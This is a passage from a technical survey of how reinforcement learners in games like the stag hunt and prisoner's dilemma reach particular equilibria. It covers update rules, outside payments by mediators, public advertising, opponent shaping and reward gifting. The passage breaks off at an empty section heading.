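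They add that a society may be better off avoiding settings close to a collapse, even if this lowers total payoffs. A small disturbance there can cause a jump that restoring the settings won't reverse. At δ = 0.27, for example, the share of stag hunters is only six percentage points above its threshold.

### Gradual updates

The size of each update can also determine which equilibrium learners reach. Many deep-learning systems make training more stable through soft updating, which moves old values part of the way towards new estimates. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, showed that soft updating can also change the basins of attraction without changing the set of equilibria.

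They studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Mutual cooperation pays R and mutual defection pays P, with R above P. Each player remembers only whether both cooperated in the previous round, which allows four strategies:

- All-defect always defects.
- Grim trigger cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise.
- All-cooperate always cooperates.
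- Anti-grim trigger defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise.

For a range of discount factors, there are two equilibria, one in which both players use all-defect and one in which both use grim trigger. Cooperating against all-defect gains nothing, but against grim trigger, cooperating after mutual cooperation preserves the chance of more cooperation, which is worth more than the immediate gain from defecting.

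The players keep their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds while they estimate Q-values against each other. Under hard updating, a player then replaces the Q-values it acts on with the new estimates. Under soft updating, it moves them a fraction α of the way toward the new estimates. Players also skip some updates at random. These update rules don't change the best reply to any strategy, so the equilibria stay the same.

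The difference appears when one player starts with all-defect and the other with grim trigger. Each would do better by adopting the other's strategy. If the defector switches first, both end up playing grim trigger, but if the grim-trigger player does, both end up defecting. Under hard updating, the two outcomes are equally likely. Overall, learners reach grim trigger from 1/4 of starting points.

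Under soft updating, each player's preference for its current action must shrink to zero before it switches. Suppose a player prefers its current action by an amount d, while the new estimates favour the other action by g. For very small steps, the time until it switches is proportional to ln(1 + d/g), so the player with more to gain tends to switch first.

According to the formulas Martucci and colleagues derived, this can favour either side. With a discount factor of 0.75, an exploration rate of 0.1, R = 0.7 and P = 0.2, the defector gains 0.69 by switching its action after mutual cooperation and the grim-trigger player gains 0.21, so about 85% of these mixed pairs end at grim trigger. If R = 0.8 and P = 0.5 instead, the defector gains 0.38 and the grim-trigger player gains 0.49, and only 39% end there.

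The same reasoning applies to the stag hunt. When one hunter prefers stag and the other hare, the hare hunter gains 1 by switching and the stag hunter gains 3. If their initial preferences are equally spread and exploration is negligible, only 1/6 of such pairs end up at stag under very gradual updating, compared with 1/2 under hard updating. This shrinks stag's basin from 1/2 to 1/3 of all starting points. The gains from switching are also the losses that define risk dominance, so slower updating favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-action games.

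Martucci and colleagues also proved that grim trigger's basin always lies between 1/16 and 3/4, whatever the size of the updates. Each player has four strategies, which makes 16 possible starting pairs. Only one of these, grim trigger against itself, is certain to end at the grim-trigger equilibrium, which gives the lower bound. The four pairs in which each player starts with either all-defect or anti-grim trigger can never reach it. The best reply to either of these strategies is all-defect, so neither player learns to cooperate after mutual cooperation. At most 12 of the 16 pairs can therefore reach the grim-trigger equilibrium, which gives the upper bound.

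Simulations with 2,000 runs per setting agreed with the theory for small updates and often for moderate ones. In one setting, 1/4 of runs reached grim trigger under hard updating, and soft updating raised that share by almost 150%. The simulations used exact Q-values, so they don't show how estimation errors would change the result.

However, a larger basin for grim trigger doesn't imply much cooperation. With exploration rate ε, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in only ε/4 of rounds in the long run, or 2.5% at ε = 0.1. One exploratory defection ends their cooperation, which resumes only when both cooperate by chance in the same round. At the same exploration rate of 0.1, two constant defectors both cooperate in 0.25% of rounds.

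### Fluctuations from finite batches

The Pavlov strategy, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, recovers much faster. After an accidental defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again. At ε = 0.1, two Pavlov players both cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) examines how often learners reach this equilibrium if they remember both players' previous moves. With infinitely large batches, which eliminate estimation error, hard updating reached it from at most 1.6% of starting points. Gradual updating with little exploration raised the maximum to 40–50%.

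Barfuss and Meylahn then used finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, so that random variation in the players' experience affected each update. Over 80% of runs reached the Pavlov equilibrium, about twice the best result without this variation. The shares of runs at all-defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while Pavlov's share kept growing. They suggest that noise dislodges learners from the other equilibria more easily than from Pavlov. This resembles the long-run effect of rare mistakes, but here the noise favours cooperation.

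The effect of batch size depended on the other parameters, and batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds showed no consistent pattern across settings, so the result doesn't mean that smaller batches are always better. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while very low rates slowed learning. With suitable settings, batch learners reached high cooperation in roughly 100,000 rounds, compared with about a million for learners that updated after every round.

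If the exploration and learning rates never fall, learners may not stay at any equilibrium. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore measured how much time learners spent at each one. For each equilibrium, they took the smallest gap between the Q-values of the two actions. They predicted that the equilibrium with the larger gap would be more stable, because random errors are less likely to reverse a large gap. Across 13,680 parameter combinations, this rule strongly predicted whether cooperation or defection dominated. In the stag hunt, the gap is 1 at stag and 3 at hare, so by this rule, hare should be more stable.

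If such learners keep switching between equilibria, their starting values therefore steer them only temporarily, but the effect can last a very long time. In some simulations with low exploration and learning rates, the starting values still affected how much time the learners spent at each equilibrium after 200 million rounds.

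## Payments from an outside party

Only someone with access to the learners can change their exploration rates and update rules. An outsider, such as a government or a marketplace operator, usually lacks this access but can pay for particular actions, which adds to the reward a learner receives for them.

### A temporary bonus in the stag hunt

Suppose an outsider pays every stag hunter a bonus of 0.4, whether or not the hunt succeeds. Hunting stag then earns 4p + 0.4 on average, so the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with 70% hunting stag passes 75% after about 0.9 units of time, and the outsider can then stop paying.

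The total cost is about 0.25 per hunter. Once everyone hunts stag, each hunter gets 1 more per unit of time than at the hare convention. Smaller bonuses cost more in total:

| Bonus | Threshold while it lasts | Time to pass 75% | Total cost per hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | never | unlimited |
| 0.25 | 69% | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 65% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The population moves slowly near the threshold, so the outsider has to pay a small bonus for much longer than a large one. The bonus must be larger if fewer hunters start out hunting stag. It has to exceed 1.4 when 40% do, and 3 when nobody does.

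A temporary bonus doesn't change which convention random mistakes favour in the long run. Mistakes favour stag only if it is risk-dominant, which requires a permanent bonus of more than 1. That is expensive, because the outsider pays each hunter more than 1 per round for a convention that is worth only 1 more per round to that hunter.

### Promises that cost nothing at the target

A permanent bonus goes mostly to hunters who don't need it, because their partners also hunt stag. The outsider could instead promise 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone. A stag hunter would then get 3 if the partner hunts hare and 4 if the partner hunts stag, so hunting stag would never be worse than hunting hare. The outsider pays nothing when both hunt stag.

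In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out what such promises can achieve. Their outsider can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. It cannot change the rules, fine anyone or forbid an action. For the promises to work, it must be able to see the players' actions, and they must trust it to pay.

In their example, two users each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. A user alone on the fast one gets 6 and a user alone on the slow one gets 4, but sharing a provider halves these payoffs. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so it promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast one and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does better on the fast provider and the second on the slow one, whatever the other does. They therefore choose different providers, and the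 outsider pays nothing.

The cheapest way to bring about a target z costs

k(z) = Σᵢ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff, z₋ᵢ is what the target prescribes for everyone else, and the maximum is over player i's possible choices xᵢ. Each term is the most that one player could gain by departing from the target alone. The cost is therefore zero exactly when the target is an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 3 each and a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, and sustaining it costs 1 per player in every round.

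Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that players avoid any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but learners may not. If everyone hunts hare, a hunter who tries stag receives the promised 3, the same as they would have received for hunting hare. Learners then have no reason to switch and could go on hunting hare forever.

### Steering any no-regret learner

A small additional payment solves this problem. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) studies a mediator who watches learners play a game for T rounds and can pay them after each one. The mediator wants the learners to play a chosen equilibrium in nearly all rounds, and wants the average payment per round to shrink towards zero as T grows.

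The mediator knows the game but not how the players learn. It assumes only that they are no-regret learners, meaning that their average regret per round tends to zero. A player's regret is how much less they earned, counting payments, than their best fixed strategy would have earned. For typical algorithms, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T.

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a small amount α to each player who follows the target, plus 1 if anyone else departs from it. In the running stag hunt, 3 is enough in place of the 1. The payoffs become:

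| Own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 + α | 3 + α |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now better by at least α whatever the partner does, so it is strictly dominant. Each time a learner hunts hare, it falls at least α further behind a hunter who always hunts stag. If its regret over T rounds is at most √T, it can hunt hare in at most √T/α of them, a share of at most 1/(α√T).

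The mediator pays α for each stag hunt and another 3 for each one that fails, so the average payment to a hunter is at most α + 3/(α√T). Lowering α reduces the payments at the target but weakens the incentive to switch from hare to stag. Zhang and colleagues balance these effects by letting α shrink at the rate T^(−1/4), so the share of hare and the average payment shrink at the same rate.

With α = 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, each hunter chooses hare at most 10% of the time and receives at most 0.4 per round, or 4,000 in total. With α = 0.01 over 100 million rounds, the limits are 1% and 0.04 per round, or 4 million in total. The second case has 10,000 times as many rounds, but the limit on the total payment is only 1,000 times as high.

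The mediator can do better in this game by dropping α and paying 4 for every failed hunt, because a successful stag hunter already gets 1 more than a hare hunter. Hunting stag then always yields 1 more than hunting hare, and over 10,000 rounds the limits fall to 1% hare and an average payment of 0.04. The general rule needs α because at some equilibria a player can switch without losing anything.

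### Why a fixed total budget fails

In both versions, the total payment grows with the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because for any fixed total budget, the mediator cannot steer some no-regret learners over a long enough period.

Their proof uses a simple coordination game, but the argument carries over to the stag hunt. Two learners might hunt hare in every round in which hare is a best reply to hare. To stop them from both hunting hare in a given round, the mediator must offer one of them more than 3 for hunting stag alone. That learner then takes the offer while the other still hunts hare. With a budget of 3,000, the mediator can afford fewer than 1,000 such rounds. In all the others, both learners hunt hare and incur no regret, since neither could have gained by switching alone. Over a million rounds, they hunt hare together more than 99.9% of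 the time, and their average regret tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

These learners are contrived, in that they go back to hare as soon as the offer ends, however often they have seen stag succeed. By contrast, the population that starts at 70% under the replicator equation needs only 0.25 per hunter. The result limits what a mediator can guarantee without knowing how the players learn. A mediator who knows more about them may be able to pay only briefly.

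### When the mediator sees only the path of play

In a game with several moves, the mediator may see what the players did but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. This makes it harder to confine large payments to failed attempts.

Zhang and colleagues show the difficulty with a stag hunt for n players. In most rounds, a randomly chosen player acts alone and gets 1/2 for hare or nothing for stag. In one round out of n + 1, on average, the players move in turn, starting with a random player. If anyone chooses hare, the round ends and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, everyone gets 1. Players cannot tell which type of round they are in, so they have to use the same strategy in both. Everyone choosing stag is the best equilibrium, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

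Suppose everyone chooses hare. The mediator could reward a player for choosing stag when it acts alone, but players also do this at the target, so the payments would never end. Otherwise, the mediator can pay only in a group round where this player moves first, chooses stag and sees the next player choose hare. Such rounds occur 1/n as often as rounds in which the player acts alone, so the payment must exceed n/2 to compensate the player for the hares it gives up. With 100 players, the payment must exceed 50, although no reward in the game exceeds 1. Because the required payment grows with the number of players, no fixed limit on a single payment is high enough for every version of this game.

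Steering becomes possible again if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T. The mediator pays everyone α when all of them followed the target, and otherwise pays a large amount P to those who did. As T grows, P increases like T^(1/8) and the average payment falls like T^(−1/8), so halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many under the earlier rule. The distance from the target still falls like T^(−1/4).

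In practice, the payments may not need to be so large. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small card games and similar benchmarks, payments capped at a fixed limit of 8 or less were usually enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target. The problem doesn't arise in the ordinary two-player stag hunt, because the path of play shows both players' complete choices.

### Mixed targets and advice

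Payments alone can also fail if the target requires players to randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a game in which two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't, and the mediator wants both to choose at random. To keep the players from settling on a matching pair, the mediator must promise substantial payments for departing from it. But players who choose at random reach every combination of actions, so the mediator has to keep making those payments.

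The mediator can solve this by tossing the coins itself and privately telling each player what to do. Following this advice is then a definite strategy, and the mediator can steer players towards it with the same payments as before. Advice also makes new targets possible. For example, a shared coin toss lets players alternate between two equilibria without failing to coordinate.

### Advertising that only some people follow

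An authority that cannot pay people can still advise them, though fewer may comply. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising* (2009), Balcan, Blum and Mansour analyse a campaign that recommends an action to every player. A random share of players follow the advice for a while, and the rest settle on their own best replies. When the campaign ends, everyone acts in their own interest until play reaches an equilibrium.

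If everyone in the running stag hunt example starts by hunting hare, a campaign for stag is sure to work only when more than 75% of hunters follow it.

Much smaller campaigns work in games where people share costs. Suppose 100 drivers share the upkeep of a road that costs 100, so each pays 1. Another road costs only 2, but a driver who moved there alone would pay the full 2. If a campaign gets ten drivers to try the cheaper road, the next driver to join pays only 2/11, or about 0.18. The rest soon follow, and the total cost drops from 100 to 2. Balcan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, if a fixed share s of the n players follows the campaign, however small that share is, the expected cost comes within a factor of about (log n)/s of the best possible.

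In games where players want to match some of their neighbours and differ from others, the share of players who must follow the advice is 1/2 if each player has many neighbours. Below that share, the campaign does almost no good, and above it the outcome is close to the best possible. In games where players choose machines for their jobs, and the machines run the jobs at different speeds, the final cost can exceed the best possible by any factor even if all but two players follow the advice. This can happen when there are as many machines as jobs.

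Zhang and colleagues criticise later work in this line for assuming that players who receive advice follow it even when doing so lowers their payoff. In the stag hunt, if 70% of players follow the campaign, those players earn 2.8 on average while it lasts, less than the 3 they would have earned from hare. A mediator who can pay players doesn't need this assumption.

### Learners with unknown payoffs

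The mediator in these results knows the players' payoffs, but an outsider often doesn't. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed how a mediator can learn the payoffs through the payments.

Suppose the mediator wants to know how much better hare is than stag for a hunter whose partner hunts hare. It tells the partner to hunt hare and pays enough to ensure that the partner does. It then offers the hunter a payment for each action. Each time the hunter chooses an action, the mediator lowers the payment for that action and raises the payment for the other. On average, the payments settle where the hunter is indifferent between the two. The mediator is then offering 3 more for stag than for hare, so hare must be worth 3 more without the payments. The mediator then repeats the process with the partner hunting stag.

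A simpler search that raises the payment for stag until the hunter switches can fail because no-regret learners respond to their whole history, not just the current offer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method works for any no-regret learner. After estimating the payoffs, the mediator can steer the players, and its average result approaches the best achievable at a rate of T^(−1/4).

The main drawback is that this can take a long time. The number of rounds needed grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of possible combinations of actions, which exceeds a million for 20 players with two actions each. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether a mediator could steer players without learning the entire game.

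Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extended the approach to games with several moves in which the mediator sees only the path of play. Their mediator learns the payoffs, computes the equilibrium that best serves its own goals and steers the players there. Over T rounds, the distance from the target falls as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8). They assume that a learner keeps a separate record of its experience for each type of message the mediator sends, so that old payments don't affect its response to new ones. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, proved related guarantees for very large populations when the mediator knows neither the rewards nor how the environment responds to actions.

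### Learners with an unknown update rule

Many learners don't satisfy the no-regret assumption, since they respond only to their current strategy and the latest rewards. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies how to steer such learners when the mediator has a list of possible update rules but doesn't know which one the learners use. The mediator has only one attempt, because it can't reset the learners, but it can practise on simulations of every rule on the list.

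One test used a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3 and learners that follow a version of the replicator equation. The learners' average speed was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator had 500 steps to bring them very close to the stag equilibrium.

| Payment strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost | Success with fast learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
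| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed from behaviour | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Payments designed for fast learners were usually too small for slow ones. The strategy that inferred the learners' speed avoided most of these failures, and it spent about a quarter less on fast learners than the strategy designed for slow ones. But a mediator who cared only about getting the learners to stag would have done best to assume they were slow.

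Learners may also respond to the payments in ways that prolong them. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, some of the ten learners slowed down when payments were high, and so collected more. These learners looked like ordinary ones until the payments were large enough to make them slow down. A strategy designed to expose them identified the learners' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random variation in the payments took more than 300.

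The mediator doesn't always need to see the learners' strategies. In a grid version of the stag hunt, Huang and colleagues trained a payment strategy that used only the recent moves of two neural-network learners. The learners went for hares without payments but learned to chase the stag when the mediator paid them.

### Who chooses the target?

In the stag hunt, a mediator can use payments to steer hunters to the hare equilibrium, even though they all prefer the stag equilibrium. It need only offer slightly more than 1 to a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag, whereas steering them to stag takes an offer of more than 3 to a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare.

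A well-meaning mediator can also choose the wrong equilibrium if it learns the payoffs from behaviour. The method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues reveals only the differences in payoff between a player's own actions. Suppose each hunter received an extra 5 whenever the partner hunted hare, whatever the hunter did. The difference between hunting stag and hunting hare would not change, so the learners would behave the same, but all-hare would now give each hunter 8 and all-stag only 4. The mediator can find the equilibria from behaviour but needs other information to tell which one is better for the players.

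Even with complete information, players may disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the battle of the sexes described earlier, the players get 10 and 2 if both choose A, 5 and 4 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A mediator who can give advice could also toss a fair coin between A and B, which gives them 7.5 and 3 on average. Three common standards of welfare each recommend something different:

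| Standard | Recommendation | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Always A | 10 | 2 |
| Largest product of gains | Fair coin toss | 7.5 | 3 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Always B | 5 | 4 |

The product standard, called Nash welfare, multiplies the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Here both would get zero without one, so A and B each score 20 and the coin toss scores 22.5. But if the players already follow B and would stay there without an agreement, any move towards A makes the second player worse off, so B is the only acceptable outcome.

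The total has a different weakness, since it depends on the units used for rewards. If the second player's designer tripled all of that player's rewards, the player could behave the same in the game without payments, but the total would be 16 at A and 17 at B, so the recommendation would switch to B. The product standard would still recommend the coin toss.

Work on steering generally leaves the choice of outcome to whoever pays. Mguni and colleagues tune incentives on simulated agents before using them in the real system. Their designer can aim for high total welfare or for a particular pattern of behaviour, such as taxis spread out to match demand. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft, Clifton and Riché consider learners with different owners and no mediator. They regard the choice of a welfare standard as an ethical judgement for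 the owners, and propose that the owners agree on one before deploying their learners, which they could do even if they don't yet know what environment the learners will face.

Each learner then adjusts its behaviour to raise the agreed measure of welfare and checks whether the other is doing the same. If it detects a deviation, it punishes the other learner for a limited time, so that an owner cannot gain by secretly deploying a selfish learner. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such learners reached the highest total payoff. When one of these learners met an ordinary selfish learner, both ended up defecting.

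Agreeing on a standard doesn't always determine a single outcome. In the driving game, keeping left and keeping right are equally good by any of these measures. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that ties can remain, and they used an additional rule to break them in their experiments.

The owners may also disagree about the standard itself, since it affects how much each gets. In the battle of the sexes, the first player's owner does best under the standard that maximises the total payoff, and the second player's owner does best under the one that favours the worse-off player. If each owner builds its preferred standard into its learner, the first learner chooses A, the second chooses B, and both get nothing. Each learner would also treat the other's choice as a departure from the agreed plan and could start to punish it. Owners might find it easier to agree early, before they know which standard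 will favour them.

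## Learners that influence other learners

A mediator steers learners from outside by paying them. A learner inside the game can steer too, because its partners learn from what it does. Most learners ignore this and treat their partners as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, a learner adjusts its own behaviour partly for the effect on its partners' next updates. (The "opponent" may be a teammate.)

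### The extra gradient term

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and their method goes by the name LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two learners' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary gradient learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays put. A LOLA learner predicts its partner's next step and tries to raise the return it will get after that step. Its update is

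Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is the learner's own step size and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies what the learner gains when its partner changes by how far its own change alters the partner's next step.

In the stag hunt, suppose two hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q. The first hunter's return is 4pq + 3(1 − p), so its ordinary gradient is 4q − 3. Its return rises by 4p per unit increase in q, and each unit increase in p adds 4η to its partner's next step, where η is the learning rate. The extra term, which accounts for the hunter's influence on its partner's learning, is the product of the two, 16ηp. If both hunters are at 0.7 and η is 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.2 and the extra term is +1.12, so a hunter that would have moved towards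 hare moves towards stag instead.

With η = 0.1 and small steps, these updates give the following results:

| Hunters that shape | Threshold if both start at the same probability | Random pairs of starting probabilities that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 12.5% |
| One | 61% | 30% |
| Both | 54% | 43% |

The extra term is zero at p = 0, because a hunter that never hunts stag gains nothing when its partner does. This kind of shaping can enlarge the basin of attraction for stag, but it can't change the behavior of hunters that always hunt hare.

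Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while ordinary learners played it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98.

### What goes wrong when both learners shape

LOLA needs detailed information about its partner's strategy. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that infers the strategy from behaviour, using a game in which two players collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Learners with full access to their partner's strategy took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to infer it.

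A LOLA learner also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes the method inconsistent when the partner uses any other rule, including LOLA itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows the harm with a game in which two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Each rider's loss is (x + y)² minus twice its own force.

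Ordinary learners settle where x + y = 1, and if they share the force equally, each has a loss of 0. Two LOLA learners with a step size of 0.1 settle where x + y = 4/3, with a loss of 0.44 each. Each pushes harder because its update assumes the other will give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

Their remedy gives the shaping term a variable weight. The weight falls when shaping would work against a more stable form of the update, and shrinks towards zero near any point where ordinary learning would stop. The modified method still played tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA and always did better in the tandem game.

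### Entering the right basin

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured how much shaping changes which equilibrium learners reach. They used the basin-entry probability, which is the chance that, after a fixed number of steps, the learners are close enough to a chosen equilibrium that ordinary learning is guaranteed to bring them to it.

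They used Meta-MAPG, a 2021 algorithm that looks several updates ahead, and split its update into three parts:

update = ordinary gradient + own-learning correction + peer-learning correction.

The own-learning correction accounts for the effect of a learner's current strategy on its own later updates. The peer-learning correction accounts for the effect on its partners' later updates, as in LOLA. At an equilibrium, the own-learning correction is zero because no learner has a reason to change, but the peer-learning correction generally isn't. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expected the steering to come from the peer-learning correction.

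In a stag hunt, pairs of learners started from each point of a 21 × 21 grid of probabilities. Ordinary learning reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the grid, and the full update reached it from 42.6%. The gains were along the boundary between the basins under ordinary learning. At 72 grid points, ordinary learning failed in most runs and the full update succeeded in at least half, while no point changed the other way.

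They then removed the corrections one at a time, using the same 100 random seeds for every version:

| Update | Cooperation in the stag hunt | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning only | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning part accounts for nearly all of the gain. Ordinary learning stayed at 27.2% when its updates were scaled up to match, so larger steps alone don't explain the improvement. Strengthening the correction helped more, and at the highest strength tested, 62.8% of the grid led to cooperation.

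The accompanying proof applies only if, near the chosen equilibrium, the correction points towards it. In the stag hunt, the first corrections pointed almost straight at the chosen equilibrium, but Shcherbinin and colleagues say that nothing guarantees this in other games.

### Fading out the correction

Learners that keep the peer-learning correction may settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because the correction doesn't vanish at the game's equilibria. The tandem riders, for example, stay at 4/3 as long as they shape and return to 1 if the shaping fades. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that learners converge to the original equilibrium if they are in its basin when the fading starts, they stay there, and the remaining corrections, each multiplied by its step size, have a finite sum.

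Like a temporary bonus, shaping fails if it stops too early. Two shaping hunters who start at 60% and stop shaping at 70% fall back to hunting hare.

Fading matters less in the stag hunt because all-stag is at the edge of the range, where p and q can't rise further, and the correction pushes the same way as the payoffs. In experiments over 2,000 steps and 80 seeds, 41.25% of runs cooperated with a constant correction and 42.50% with one that faded, compared with 31.25% under ordinary learning. These results show no measurable benefit from fading, so it is a safeguard for other games.

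The results with neural networks are much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran 25 seeds of each version on five tasks, and the versions differed on only one, in which two cooks on either side of a counter must work together to deliver soup. Learners with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average score, 4.77, against 3.10 for ordinary learners and 2.71 for the full update. But the median was zero for every version, and without one run that scored 117, the highest average would have been about 0.09. When the correction stopped at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task.

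### How many runs a test of steering needs

With results this variable, a handful of runs can easily mislead. Suppose the true success rates are p₁ without an intervention and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

random starts in each arm. For 27% and 43%, this gives 136, and a slightly more exact formula gives 139, so about 140 is a sensible target. To tell 27% from 35%, the experimenter would need about 520. With five runs per arm, which is common in this field, the arms must differ by at least four successes before the result is significant.

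Using the same starts in both arms greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If the intervention turns 16% of starts from failures into successes and never does the reverse, about 50 pairs are enough to detect the effect. The stag hunt used the same 100 seeds in both arms, so its results are stronger evidence than one would infer from the overlap between the separate confidence intervals for 27% and 42%.

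### Gifts between learners

Learners can also influence one another through rewards. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), each player can add a gift to its action, transferring a fixed amount of its own reward to its partner and leaving the total unchanged. In a game played once, a gift always lowers the giver's reward, so no pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes) includes gifts, and the game's original pure-strategy equilibria remain. Gifts occur only while the players are still learning.

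In Wang and colleagues' gradient model of the one-shot game, gifts affect learning only by lowering the giver's average reward. Both actions without a gift then look better than average, and the one the giver already takes more often gains most. For hunters who start with a probability of hunting stag above 1/2 but below the threshold, that action is stag. Wang and colleagues say that gifts reduce the partner's risk, but a gift arrives whichever animal the partner hunts, so it can't make stag the partner's better choice.

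They also trained neural-network Q-learners 1,024 times on each of several stag hunts, with a gift of 10. Hunting together paid 2, the safe action paid 1, and the payoff for hunting alone varied:

| Payoff for hunting alone | Threshold | Reached stag without gifts | Reached stag with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 92% | 0% | 19.0% |

The first row is the running stag hunt example with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Gifts didn't help there, though the small fall could be chance, even with 1,024 runs per arm. Gifts did help when hunting alone carried a large penalty. The benefit was smaller in groups, and with four players success rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

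A learner can influence its partner more directly by rewarding it for what it did. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes a 2020 method in which learners reward one another and learn which incentives to offer from the incentives' effect across pairs of episodes. In the stag hunt, a partner who expects to meet a stag hunter 40% of the time needs an extra 1.4 for hunting stag to be indifferent between stag and hare. A hunter who gives the partner slightly more than that is left with just under 2.6 from a shared stag, less than the 3 it could get from hare. Giving the reward is worthwhile only because the hunter can stop once the partner has learned to expect a stag hunter. Such methods need a way for learners to transfer reward to one another, which many environments lack.

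### Reciprocators

Zhou and colleagues avoid this requirement by having a learner reward and punish its partner through its ordinary actions. Their "Reciprocator" keeps a running balance of how much the partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the partner. During training, it receives an extra reward equal to

current balance × effect of its present action on the partner's expected return.

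It therefore gains from helping a partner to whom it owes something and from harming one that owes it.

Suppose a Reciprocator hunts stag half the time, so a partner that hunts stag can expect a return of 2. If the Reciprocator hunts hare, the partner gets 0 and the balance becomes +2 in the partner's favour. If the partner hunts stag again and the Reciprocator joins it, the partner's return is 2 above expectation, so the Reciprocator receives an extra 4. If the Reciprocator hunts hare again instead, it loses 4.

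The same bookkeeping could do harm in a stag hunt. If the partner misses a hunt, the balance turns negative, and the Reciprocator gains by abandoning the partner next time. Such retaliation punishes a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it also teaches the partner that hunting stag is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the coin game.

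In the prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator and an ordinary learner averaged −1.03 and −1.06, close to full cooperation. In a version with sampled rounds, they cooperated intermittently. Once the ordinary learner became predictable, the Reciprocator's extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more, which restored the extra reward and led the Reciprocator to cooperate again.

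### Steering through one chosen agent

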